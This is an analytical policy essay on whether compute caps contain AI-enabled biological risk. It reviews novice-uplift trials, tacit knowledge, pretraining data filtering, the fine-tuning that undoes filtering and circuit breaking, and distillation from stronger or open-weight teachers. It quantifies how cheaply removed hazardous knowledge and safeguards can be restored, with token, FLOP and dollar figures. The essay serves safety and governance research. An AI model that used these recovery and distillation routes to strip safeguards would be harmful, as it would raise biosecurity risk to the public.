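Testing a model alone leaves out the user, who may ask poor questions or believe a wrong answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how well people with little or no experience of complex biology did on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each of them worked either with or without models throughout. Everyone could search the internet and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

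Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a language model.

The models often did better alone than with a person using them. Participants apparently did not make full use of the models, perhaps because they could not tell which answers to trust. These trials resemble benchmarks more than laboratory work, because a participant who copied the model's answer faithfully would have received the model's score.

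The UK AI Security Institute used a different task, asking non-experts to write plans for a complex virology experiment. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a fifth of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean that a little over half of the other group did. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of AI-written plans would work, but the participants only had to write plans, not carry them out.

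### Trials in a laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve the term "real uplift" for an improvement in what an unskilled person can do at the bench. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never done bench work attempted a common, harmless procedure that took three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone.

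On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. The observations are more informative than the count. An earlier version of the study used a model that took visual input and gave spoken answers, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

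A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people for the research organisation Active Site. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked without instructions or a teacher on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

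The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. The table separately lists results for the first task, growing cells, which is a routine skill in many laboratories.

| Share of participants succeeding | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks, the researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Central tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
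| Central tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost nobody completed the central tasks, and the models made no detectable difference to how many did. People with the models succeeded at growing cells more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

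Other results suggested a small benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated that a person with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

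With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Any such study can have this problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can do without AI, since uplift cannot show up if the comparison group succeeds anyway. But if almost nobody can do the task with AI either, the trial measures very little.

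The participants' work was also easier than a real project in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one process. It was harder in others, because they could study only during sessions and the trial ended after eight weeks. GovAI says that researchers don't yet know whether trials of this kind overstate or understate real effects, and recommends repeating them about every six months.

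Another limit is the age of the models. Participants used models from mid-2025, including o3, and received GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Much stronger models have appeared since. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success at growing cells. The institute gives no numbers for its studies, so they cannot outweigh the published trial.

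### Tacit knowledge

One explanation for the disappointing results is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. Language models learn mainly from text, so if the decisive knowledge was never written down, neither more pretraining nor fine-tuning on scientific papers would supply it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, defends this view from the history of state weapons programmes. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received extensive written instructions and samples but still took five years. They needed the original scientists to work beside them, and then three more years to adapt the process to the new site. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that an AI model's instructions, however detailed, are still only written instructions,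 and that a novice cannot see the errors in them. Some of the knowledge is also spread across a team, so no single member has all of it and much of it is lost when the team breaks up.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too many different things. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

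The two sides disagree mainly about what a weapons project needs, and less about what text can teach. Text cannot give someone manual skill, but a person can practise and can use a model to find out what to practise. Some expert judgment could be written down but hasn't been, or is scattered across obscure places, and a model trained on enough text could plausibly supply part of it. The knowledge held by a team is harder to replace, and neither laboratory trial tested it, because the participants worked alone on separate tasks.

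In Active Site's study, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that watching someone work teaches things that text does not. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the participants' conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that a lack of hand skills explained fewer of the failures than it had seemed to. In one task, participants first had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the group with models had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. But the participants'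 notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The team expects a new trial to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the laboratory work, and better advice in a transcript does not establish that people would get better results in the laboratory.

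Professional scientists report an experience similar to that of the novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### When fine-tuning raises a proxy score

If a developer fine-tunes a model below the compute cap on biology papers and its WMDP-Bio score rises from 30 to 45 percent, the model may have learned biology. But it may also have learned to favour long answer options, which would be enough to produce the whole rise.

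O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the training data of several models, then tried to make the models still more ignorant by training them on deliberately false documents about the same subjects. Their test scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. A fine-tuning study therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of false or irrelevant text, and it should use questions that are hard to answer from such patterns alone.

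If the gain remains after those checks, the model can probably recall more facts. That is still weak evidence of uplift, because a person with an internet connection could look up many of the same facts.

A small model that has gained fifteen points on WMDP-Bio is still far from providing real help. It has shown much less ability than o3, which outscored nearly all the virologists on a much harder test. Even so, participants in Active Site's trial who could use o3 completed the central tasks no more often than people without it. The small model would need to do well at troubleshooting, and then measurably improve what people can do in a laboratory, before anyone could call it dangerous with much confidence.

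A low score on WMDP-Bio doesn't prove that a model is safe either. As researchers normally run it, the benchmark tests what a model has memorised, and a model that remembers little may still make good use of a document it is given.

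## Fine-tuning on specialist literature

Fine-tuning on a field's literature takes very little compute, so whether it weakens a compute cap depends on what the model gains from it.

Some models were trained on material about a dangerous subject and then trained not to discuss it, and fine-tuning can undo that second step. Others were never trained on such material, and fine-tuning can add it. Either way, the model ends up roughly as capable in the subject as an ordinary model of its size and training. A cap can still work if governments set it low enough that ordinary models below it are harmless. It would be much less effective if fine-tuning could raise a small model to the level of one trained with ten or a hundred times the compute.

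### Removing a subject and putting it back

An ordinary language model is trained on a little text about almost everything, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement after fine-tuning comes from new knowledge.

Researchers get around this problem by pretraining two models in the same way, except that one model's data contains little or no text on a chosen subject. They then fine-tune that model on the missing subject and record the recovery cost, which is the amount of compute it needs to match the other model.

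For policy, the most useful figure is the recovery cost as a share of the pretraining compute. Both amounts are roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so almost everything cancels:

recovery share = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

Leaving a subject out of pretraining would be close to permanent if putting it back took a large share of the original training compute, since few people could afford that much. If the share is tiny, almost anyone with the weights and the right text can put it back.

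The researchers also fine-tune the model on text unrelated to the subject, which helps to tell whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. If the ability comes back, the model must have had it all along.

### A language model that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues, whose corrected versions of WMDP-Bio are described above, ran this experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens, as in the earlier 7-billion-parameter example. For the filtered models, they removed documents containing terms typical of research on biological threats, up to about 9 percent of the total. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

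The table gives the scores before any fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 25 percent on both biology tests.

| Model | Biology, corrected multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strictest filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Filter that spared more harmless text | 34% | 27% | 58% |

Filtering removed most of the models' knowledge of the subject and left their general knowledge intact. But even the unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject was limited. Its score of 43 percent, after the earlier correction for guessing, implies that it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing, compared with roughly one in eight for the filtered models. A filtered model that regained all the lost knowledge would therefore still have to guess on most of the test.

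O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 weight updates and about 305 million tokens. The models' scores rose, but more slowly than those of models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that takes a model pretrained on unfiltered data and trains it to scramble its processing of the dangerous subject. Circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

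The two safeguards differed even more clearly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated text (general encyclopedia articles). The circuit-broken models regained their biology knowledge and the filtered models did not, because circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had largely kept the models from learning it. So when a filtered model improves after fine-tuning on relevant papers, at least part of the improvement comes from new knowledge. This qualifies the claim that fine-tuning only brings out what a model has already learned.

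### Did the models recover?

Researchers have described the figure of 305 million tokens in two incompatible ways. O'Brien and colleagues stress in the abstract of *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning up to that point, which would mean that recovering the lost performance takes more than 305 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, later published a study of protein models by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Its introduction gives 305 million tokens as the maximum needed for recovery.

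The results support the first. In an article about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that all the models improved but that the filtered ones were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model after the fine-tuning. O'Brien, the lead author, uses stronger words in an online summary, describing performance as "still well below the no-filtering baseline". The experiment stopped at 305 million tokens, before the filtered models had caught up, so nobody knows how much fine-tuning they would need to do so.

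The filtered model's scores rose with fine-tuning, so co-author Stephen Casper overstated its resistance when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that it had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that they may not have found the most effective way to fine-tune the models, in which case recovery could take less fine-tuning than their experiment suggests.

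The compute involved was small on any reading:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (305 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

By the rule of thumb, pretraining took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so fine-tuning used about 0.06 percent as much compute. O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure for pretraining, 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. That would lower the share to nearer 0.04 percent.

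The hardware records are consistent with this. Pretraining took about 15,600 chip-hours on H100s. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs took close to 10 hours on a single H200, a later Nvidia chip, and would cost about $50.

If complete recovery needed ten times as many tokens, it would cost about $500 and use 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.6 percent of pretraining compute. If it needed a hundred times as many, it would cost around $5,000 and still use well under 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval for post-training. The difference between the two descriptions matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know how well filtering works, but it has little effect on whether a compute cap would catch someone reversing the filtering.

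O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" and that someone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run many more.

### Complete recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues did continue until their models had recovered. These were protein language models, which read proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use them to predict how proteins fold or how a mutation will affect a protein. The models can't read a scientific paper, answer a question or advise a beginner, so the study bears on how models regain a missing subject but doesn't directly measure uplift from a chatbot.

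The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. For the filtered versions, the researchers left out viral proteins, and the strictest filter also excluded their close relatives. Even this filter removed less than 5 percent of the database entries.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored by the correlation between their ranking and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, so filtering removed nearly two-thirds of the improvement from greater size. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

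Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed between 14 × 10^18 and 24 × 10^18 FLOP to match its unfiltered twin at filling in hidden letters. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. At $4 an hour for an H100, the compute cost between $47 and $79. The model recovered sooner on the mutation test, after 5 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

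Pretraining that model took about

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (315 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP,

so recovery needed between 0.25 and 0.42 percent as much. The models paid a small price in accuracy on non-viral proteins, about a tenth or less of what they regained on viral ones.

The absolute amount of compute needed for recovery rose steeply with model size. A model with 150 million parameters needed at most 0.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and one with 650 million needed between 4.1 × 10^18 and 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Maiwald and colleagues think recovery could plausibly become a serious expense for much larger models.

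The trend is less clear when recovery compute is measured as a share of pretraining compute. That share rose from between 0.10 and 0.16 percent at 150 million parameters to about 0.35 percent at 650 million. The range for 3 billion parameters includes 0.35 percent, so the share may have stopped rising. Small differences are also hard to trust because each size had only one pretraining run per filter. If the share stayed near 0.4 percent, recovery for a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and cost around $13,000 at the same prices. This is a long extrapolation from protein models, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

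The distinction between hidden and missing knowledge was also less clear than in *Deep Ignorance*. Further training on permitted, non-viral data closed part of the gap on viral proteins, but a gap remained because the same training helped the unfiltered model more. General knowledge of proteins could evidently replace only some of the missing examples.

### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied ordinary text models and used medicine as the subject to filter out. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, too few for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford compared a filter that removed whole documents about medicine with one that removed only the medical words and phrases within documents.

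The finer filter was much more effective than the document filter. The largest model trained with it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for the document filter. Models trained with either filter scored close to chance on two medical exams. They still wrote fluent sentences, but these could be false, as when one model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

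Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to do this, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams trained their models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as is usual, so pretraining compute rose much faster than the number of parameters. Dividing by pretraining compute therefore makes the share fall even if recovery takes more compute.

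*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a similar design and published the token counts. After document filtering, its 113-million-parameter model needed 130,000 tokens of medical papers to recover, and its 1-billion-parameter model needed 100,000. The larger model used about seven times as much compute to recover, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. But it had also been pretrained on nine times as much text, so its recovery share was only 0.0005 percent, compared with 0.006 percent for the small model.

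Results disagree on how model size affects recovery. In the protein study, the number of tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, at least up to 650 million parameters, while in medicine it fell slightly. Maiwald and colleagues explain their own result by two opposing effects. Larger models learn more from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering also leaves them with more to catch up on. Either effect could be larger in a different subject.

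A hundred thousand tokens is about as much text as a novel. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on three thousand times as much, and the models still did not fully recover. The results probably differ mainly because the studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict the next word of a medical paper as well as its twin could. A model can get much better at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of such papers, but it has to learn the facts to answer factual questions. Measurements based on text prediction therefore probably underestimate how much training a model needs to regain useful knowledge.

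Developers can make recovery harder. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to train the model to be worse at predicting medical text. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about twenty times as many as after filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as many as after filtering alone, so the method seems to work better on larger models. It also did little damage to performance on other subjects. Even so, recovery took only 0.01 percent of the pretraining compute.

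The next table collects the results, with compute and shares calculated by the rule of thumb.

| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | Fine-tuning (FLOP) | Share | Caught up with its twin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, biology papers | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.06% | no, still behind when the test ended |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 150 million parameters, proteins | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.3–0.4 × 10^18 | 0.10–0.16% | yes |
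| Maiwald and colleagues, 650 million parameters, proteins | 1.2 × 10^21 | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 | 0.33–0.37% | yes |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, proteins | 5.7 × 10^21 | 14–24 × 10^18 | 0.25–0.42% | yes |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, medicine, filtering only | 1.3 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^14 | 0.0005% | yes, at predicting text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, medicine, filtering and suppression | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 0.01% | yes, at predicting text |

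One objection to filtering, raised by a commenter on O'Brien's summary, is that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from the general science left in its training data. If so, larger models should lose less from filtering, but they lost more in both the protein study and Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. However, the largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and the commenter was worried about future systems that reason far better.

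### Going beyond the size class

All of these experiments measure success against an unfiltered model of the same size, so a model that passes has regained what it would have known without filtering. Maiwald and colleagues gave a recovered 3-billion-parameter model and its unfiltered counterpart the same further training on laboratory measurements, and the two finished within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins. These studies did not test whether a small model can match a much larger one.

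The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was also a weak baseline, because O'Brien and colleagues had stopped its training early. They compared it with popular open-weight models of similar size.

| Model | Corrected multiple choice | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | 43% | 36% |
| Google's Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 52% | 36% |
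| The Allen Institute's OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 58% | 43% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 46% |

An 8-billion-parameter model could be trained on almost 21 trillion tokens before reaching a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so all of these models are probably below the cap. The comparison suggests that longer and better training below the cap can make more difference than filtering did. Llama scored 21 points above the unfiltered model on the corrected multiple-choice questions, while filtering had lowered the score by 8 or 9. Some of Llama's lead may come from test-taking skill. Gemma, for example, outscored the unfiltered model only when the answer options were shown.

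A realistic misuser who wanted a small model competent in biology would therefore have little reason to start with a weak, filtered one. They could download a stronger model of the same size and fine-tune that. The recovery experiments can't show how much fine-tuning would improve the stronger model, because they began with models that had an artificial gap in their knowledge.

Minerva, one of the cases in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning on scientific papers can make a model outperform others of its size. Its compute-equivalent gain was about 5 on easier mathematics and general science and far larger on hard mathematics, but the smaller gain is more relevant to broad scientific competence.

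But Minerva's fine-tuning used about 10 percent as much compute as its original training, roughly 180 times the share in *Deep Ignorance*. For a model pretrained on 550 billion tokens, 10 percent would mean 55 billion tokens of specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens by going through their collection of papers twice, so it contained only about 150 million tokens of distinct text. Mathematics and general science have enough literature for training on Minerva's scale. A narrow field may not, and a model trained on the same papers hundreds of times will probably learn less and less from them. A stronger model could generate more text, but the small model would then be learning from a teacher as well as the literature.

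If fine-tuning used the same share of training compute as Minerva's, it would take 10^23 FLOP for a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft's ban on post-training begins at that amount. The 7-billion-parameter model would need only 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which requires no approval. The draft could therefore restrain this kind of improvement in the strongest lawful models but not in much smaller ones.

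A narrower skill may need far less text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier improved greatly at school mathematics after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. This shows that small size alone doesn't prevent large improvements, but it is weak evidence about weapons because school problems, unlike laboratory projects, are short and easy to check.

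### Data and skill

When fine-tuning compute costs $50 or $80, other expenses matter more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle. They note that WMDP's datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000, and conclude that a suitable collection of text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Some of that $200,000 paid for writing the questions, which a misuser wouldn't need. But WMDP covers fairly harmless material, and dangerous information could be much harder to gather and check.

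Data are less of an obstacle for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing them from their estimate. But they see some promise in controlling access to new data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models seem to need examples from a family to perform well on it.

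Fine-tuning also requires some engineering skill, but *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, GovAI, 2026) concludes that coding agents are reducing how much is needed.

A compute cap doesn't change the price of data or the skill needed to use them. If data are the real obstacle, controls on dangerous datasets may do more than a stricter limit on fine-tuning compute. It is hard to estimate how much protection they would give because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, researchers don't yet understand how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

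## Distillation from stronger models

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. A narrow field may have too little literature to teach a small model much, but the teacher can write more text on the subject. Distillation is harder to control with a compute cap than fine-tuning on papers, because much of the compute behind the student's ability was used to train the teacher.

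### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the only target is the token that came next in the text. If the text reads "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup", training makes "cup" more likely and every other word less likely, including sensible alternatives such as "mug".

A teacher provides a fuller target. When the student can see the teacher's probabilities, distillation works as follows:

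1. The teacher reads the passage and gives every possible next token a probability, say 70 percent to "cup", 20 percent to "mug" and 10 percent to "bowl".
2. The student reads the same passage and gives its own probabilities, say 40, 40 and 20 percent.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and the process moves on to the next token.

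The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, it is

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(a) × log(*p*(a) / *q*(a)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token *a*. In the example this gives

0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.18

with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a slightly different formula, −Σ *p*(a) × log *q*(a). It differs from the divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so training the student to reduce one also reduces the other.

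Someone who has the teacher's weights can read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, but paid services generally return only text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, therefore describes distillation from a paid service as training on synthetic data. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers as it would any other document.

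Text is enough because a model normally writes by picking each token at random according to its probabilities. If the teacher completed the tea sentence a thousand times, it would write "cup" about 700 times. A student trained on all thousand sentences would minimize its error by giving "cup" a probability of 70 percent. Training on text therefore moves the student toward the same probabilities, but it takes more examples, since each sentence shows only one of the words the teacher could have written.

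### Compute the student never spent

The teacher's developer has already used compute to find the patterns that the student copies. This is clearest with reasoning, where a model trained by reinforcement learning produces many failed attempts before it learns to solve hard problems reliably, and a student can train on the successful solutions alone.

Epoch AI distinguishes three amounts of compute behind a distilled model, of which policies typically count only the student's own training. A simplified version of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use gives each of them:

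- student's training ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- teacher's scoring ≈ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- teacher's training ≈ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

Scoring means computing the teacher's probabilities for the text the student reads. It takes only two operations per parameter because the teacher's weights stay fixed.

Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 10.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and has the teacher score every token.

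| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Cap at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 5 × 10^23 | under |
| Student's training and teacher's scoring | 2.6 × 10^24 | over |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 1.05 × 10^25 | over |
| All three | 1.26 × 10^25 | over |

Training the student uses half the compute the cap allows, but the student learns from a teacher trained with ten times the cap. The teacher's scoring alone takes four times as much compute as the student's training, because the teacher is so much larger. Scoring would take far less compute if the developer used the teacher only for a short round of post-training, and less per student if the developer saved the teacher's probabilities and trained several students on them.

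Large developers already distill from stronger models. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text that GPT-4o wrote. Generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case.

### How much a teacher saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten. Their evidence is mostly old and comes from general tasks. They cite TinyBERT, an early distilled language model that was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and Orca, which needed a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The Orca figure comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm that survey's estimate of a tenfold gain.

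Comparing a student with its teacher can exaggerate how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, another early student, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A model of the same size might have come close without a teacher, so the fair comparison is between a distilled model and an equally good model trained without distillation. In the one such comparison of language models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute.

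If distillation saves a factor of ten in training compute, a student trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold. If it saves a factor of 2.5, the student would fall somewhat short of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Distillation may also save less compute when a developer wants to surpass the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which a new reinforcement-learning system reused the work of an older one. It needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old system, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. These were not language models, so the numbers are a loose guide at best.

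Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, ran a much larger set of controlled experiments. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of student compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining did at least as well.

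A teacher therefore mostly gives a student a head start, and no single factor describes the saving at every scale. Distillation during pretraining may add little if a developer is going to train a small model on many trillions of tokens anyway. However, these experiments measured how well models predict ordinary web text, so they don't show how much a student gains when it learns to reason from a teacher's worked solutions after pretraining.

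### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In the same experiments, a student of fixed size, trained on a fixed amount of text, improved at first as the teacher got better and then got worse. The probabilities of a very good teacher were harder for the student to reproduce. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap, and they attribute it to a difference in how well teacher and student can learn, of which size is only one part. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text.

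*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect as a general constraint on the choice of teacher, though it notes that the measured curves come from distillation in pretraining. It also argues against using the largest teacher on practical grounds, because scoring with it uses compute that could have gone into training the student further.

The capacity gap supports both sides of the argument about caps. It limits what a small student can absorb, which supports the view that a cap still binds. But it also means that somebody with a small student may not need the best closed model, because a good open-weight teacher could work just as well.

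A student model can also learn a teacher's style without gaining much of its ability. Tone, layout and confident phrasing recur in nearly every answer, so they are easy to learn. Any particular fact appears in only a few answers, and the reasoning behind a conclusion may not appear at all. A novice who can't check the student's advice could think it much more competent than it is.

In Anthropic's tests, student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming test, while those trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's findings. Without the students' scores before distillation, we can't tell how much they gained in total, but even those trained on summaries scored high.

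A study from January 2026 found that training weaker open models on a frontier model's outputs closed part of the gap between them on tests related to chemical weapons.

### Strong open-weight teachers already exist

Anyone can now download a capable teacher model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and run it where no company can monitor or refuse their requests.

Distillation from such a teacher would fit on hardware that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, fine-tuned it on a set of example answers that Interconnects puts at 20 billion tokens. Generating that much text with DeepSeek-V3 would take about

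2 × (37 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

and training a 7-billion-parameter student on it would take another 8 × 10^20. Sixteen H100s could do both in about a day and a half at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real job would take longer, but neither step comes near 10^22 FLOP, the level at which post-training would need approval.

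For anything that today's public models can do, this supports the view that post-training defeats a cap. But anyone with the teacher's weights can use the teacher itself, which is usually more capable than the student. Distillation mainly makes the ability cheaper to run and easier to hide, because a small model needs less hardware. When the teacher is public, most of the danger comes from the teacher, so a rule against distillation would remove little of it.

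A teacher model also can't pass on facts it never learned. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were pretrained on filtered data, so they should be poor teachers of hazardous biology even if they reason well.

### The teacher is a paid service

Distillation matters most when the best teacher model is available only through its developer. A student model trained on the teacher's answers is outside the developer's control, and the student's owner can publish its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that such students are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

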